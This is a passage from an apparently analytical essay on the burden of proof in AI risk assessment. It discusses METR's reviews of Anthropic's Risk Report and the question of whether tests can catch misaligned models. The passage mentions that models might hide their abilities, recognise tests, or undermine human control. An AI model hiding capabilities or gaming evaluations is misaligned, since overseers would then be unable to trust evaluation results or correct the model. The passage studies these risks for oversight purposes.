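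This is well below the doctors' 0.5%, so the hospital would use the summariser. It would expect 150 dangerous mistakes a year instead of 375, and would count a year's delay as 225 avoidable mistakes. Defenders of this position can say that it holds the new system and the old practice to the same standard. A rule that requires proof only for the new system protects the old practice even if nobody ever tested it.

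However, the estimate depends on the starting belief and on how many failures the check catches. With a check that catches 1% of failures, the same starting belief and the same clean test give an average rate of about 10%. With a check that catches nothing, the average stays at the starting belief, 50%. A supplier who started by assuming that failures are rare would get a much lower number from the same test. So the best estimate is most useful where the hospital already has a fairly good measure, and the dispute is mainly about cases where it doesn't.

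An average also hides rare disasters. Suppose the hospital counts a wasted minute of a doctor's time as one point of harm and a death as a million points. If half of the summaries waste a minute and one in ten million causes a death, the expected harm per summary (probability times severity) is 0.5 points from wasted minutes and 0.1 from deaths. A hospital that ranked its problems by expected harm would work on the wasted minutes first.

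Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act doesn't work like this. It bans some uses because they severely interfere with people's rights, even if the probability of harm is low, and then makes exceptions for certain purposes. They favour an approach in which a regulator first ranks the possible harms by severity, which doesn't require exact numbers, and then focuses on estimating the probabilities of the worst ones. The regulator would also weigh the system's benefits and the costs of regulation. They also recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would make it harder for a provider to pick the most convenient one.

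The severity of a possible failure also helps determine how much proof to require. A bad summary harms one patient at a time, and the hospital can start in one clinic, tell doctors to keep opening the record, and switch the system off if mistakes turn up. The hospital can reasonably act on its best estimate because it will learn whether the estimate was wrong while the damage is still small. The argument for assuming the worst is much stronger when a single failure could be catastrophic and irreversible.

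### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a case of that kind. It assesses the risk that Anthropic's models will cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means acting on aims their developers didn't intend. The report argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from very low previously, though it thought the evidence could still support the earlier rating.

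The report lists several ways it might be wrong. Models might hide their abilities better, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Their abilities and tendencies might also change suddenly as they get larger. If a model can hide its abilities or recognise a test, the tests may miss the failures they are meant to detect, and Anthropic doesn't know what share of those failures they catch.

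In October, METR published its assessment of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

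These findings are compatible because one is an estimate of the risk and the other concerns the evidence for that estimate. Wilson and colleagues would call this a low estimate with weak knowledge. It also matters why the estimate is low. If few patients come to harm because doctors still read every record, the low rate of harm is little evidence about the quality of the summaries, and the hospital can't rely on it once the doctors stop reading. Similarly, a model that isn't capable of causing a catastrophe is fairly safe whatever its aims, but this doesn't show that a more capable successor would be safe.

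People with different views on the burden of proof can accept everything in the review and still disagree about what Anthropic should do. Someone who wants neutral documentation already has it, since METR published both the estimate and its doubts. Someone who acts on the best estimate would let Anthropic continue with these models. Someone who assumes the worst plausible value would want Anthropic to show that its tests could catch a misaligned model, or to show convincingly that the models couldn't do catastrophic harm.

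It isn't clear that any developer could meet the first of those demands today. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. People who think the danger is great will see this as a reason to slow down until better methods exist, while those who think it is small will think the demand blocks every system, including safe ones. The disagreement about the burden of proof therefore depends on how bad each side thinks the worst outcome is, which no review of the evidence has settled.

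Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the third version of the company's safety policy dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. By Mowshowitz's account, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Under the old commitment, a lack of evidence counted against going ahead. Anthropic now has to judge case by case, so the quality of its judgement and of outside reviews matters more.

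METR has come to similarly divided conclusions about another risk, that AI could speed up research and development so much that catastrophe follows. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Here too, whether Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed depends on the burden of proof. It should have if a plausible crossing is enough, but perhaps not if it must first consider a crossing likely. Waiting for certainty would defeat much of the purpose of an early warning.

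More access can help reviewers, but only up to a point. Jurkovic and colleagues based their fairly brief October review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic said it wanted to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

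METR had a great deal of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and learned what Anthropic knew. Much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure what to make of it.

Outsiders know even less, because although METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. Cotra also thinks that checking companies' current claims matters less than producing new evidence, because most of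 those claims are too vague to confirm or refute.
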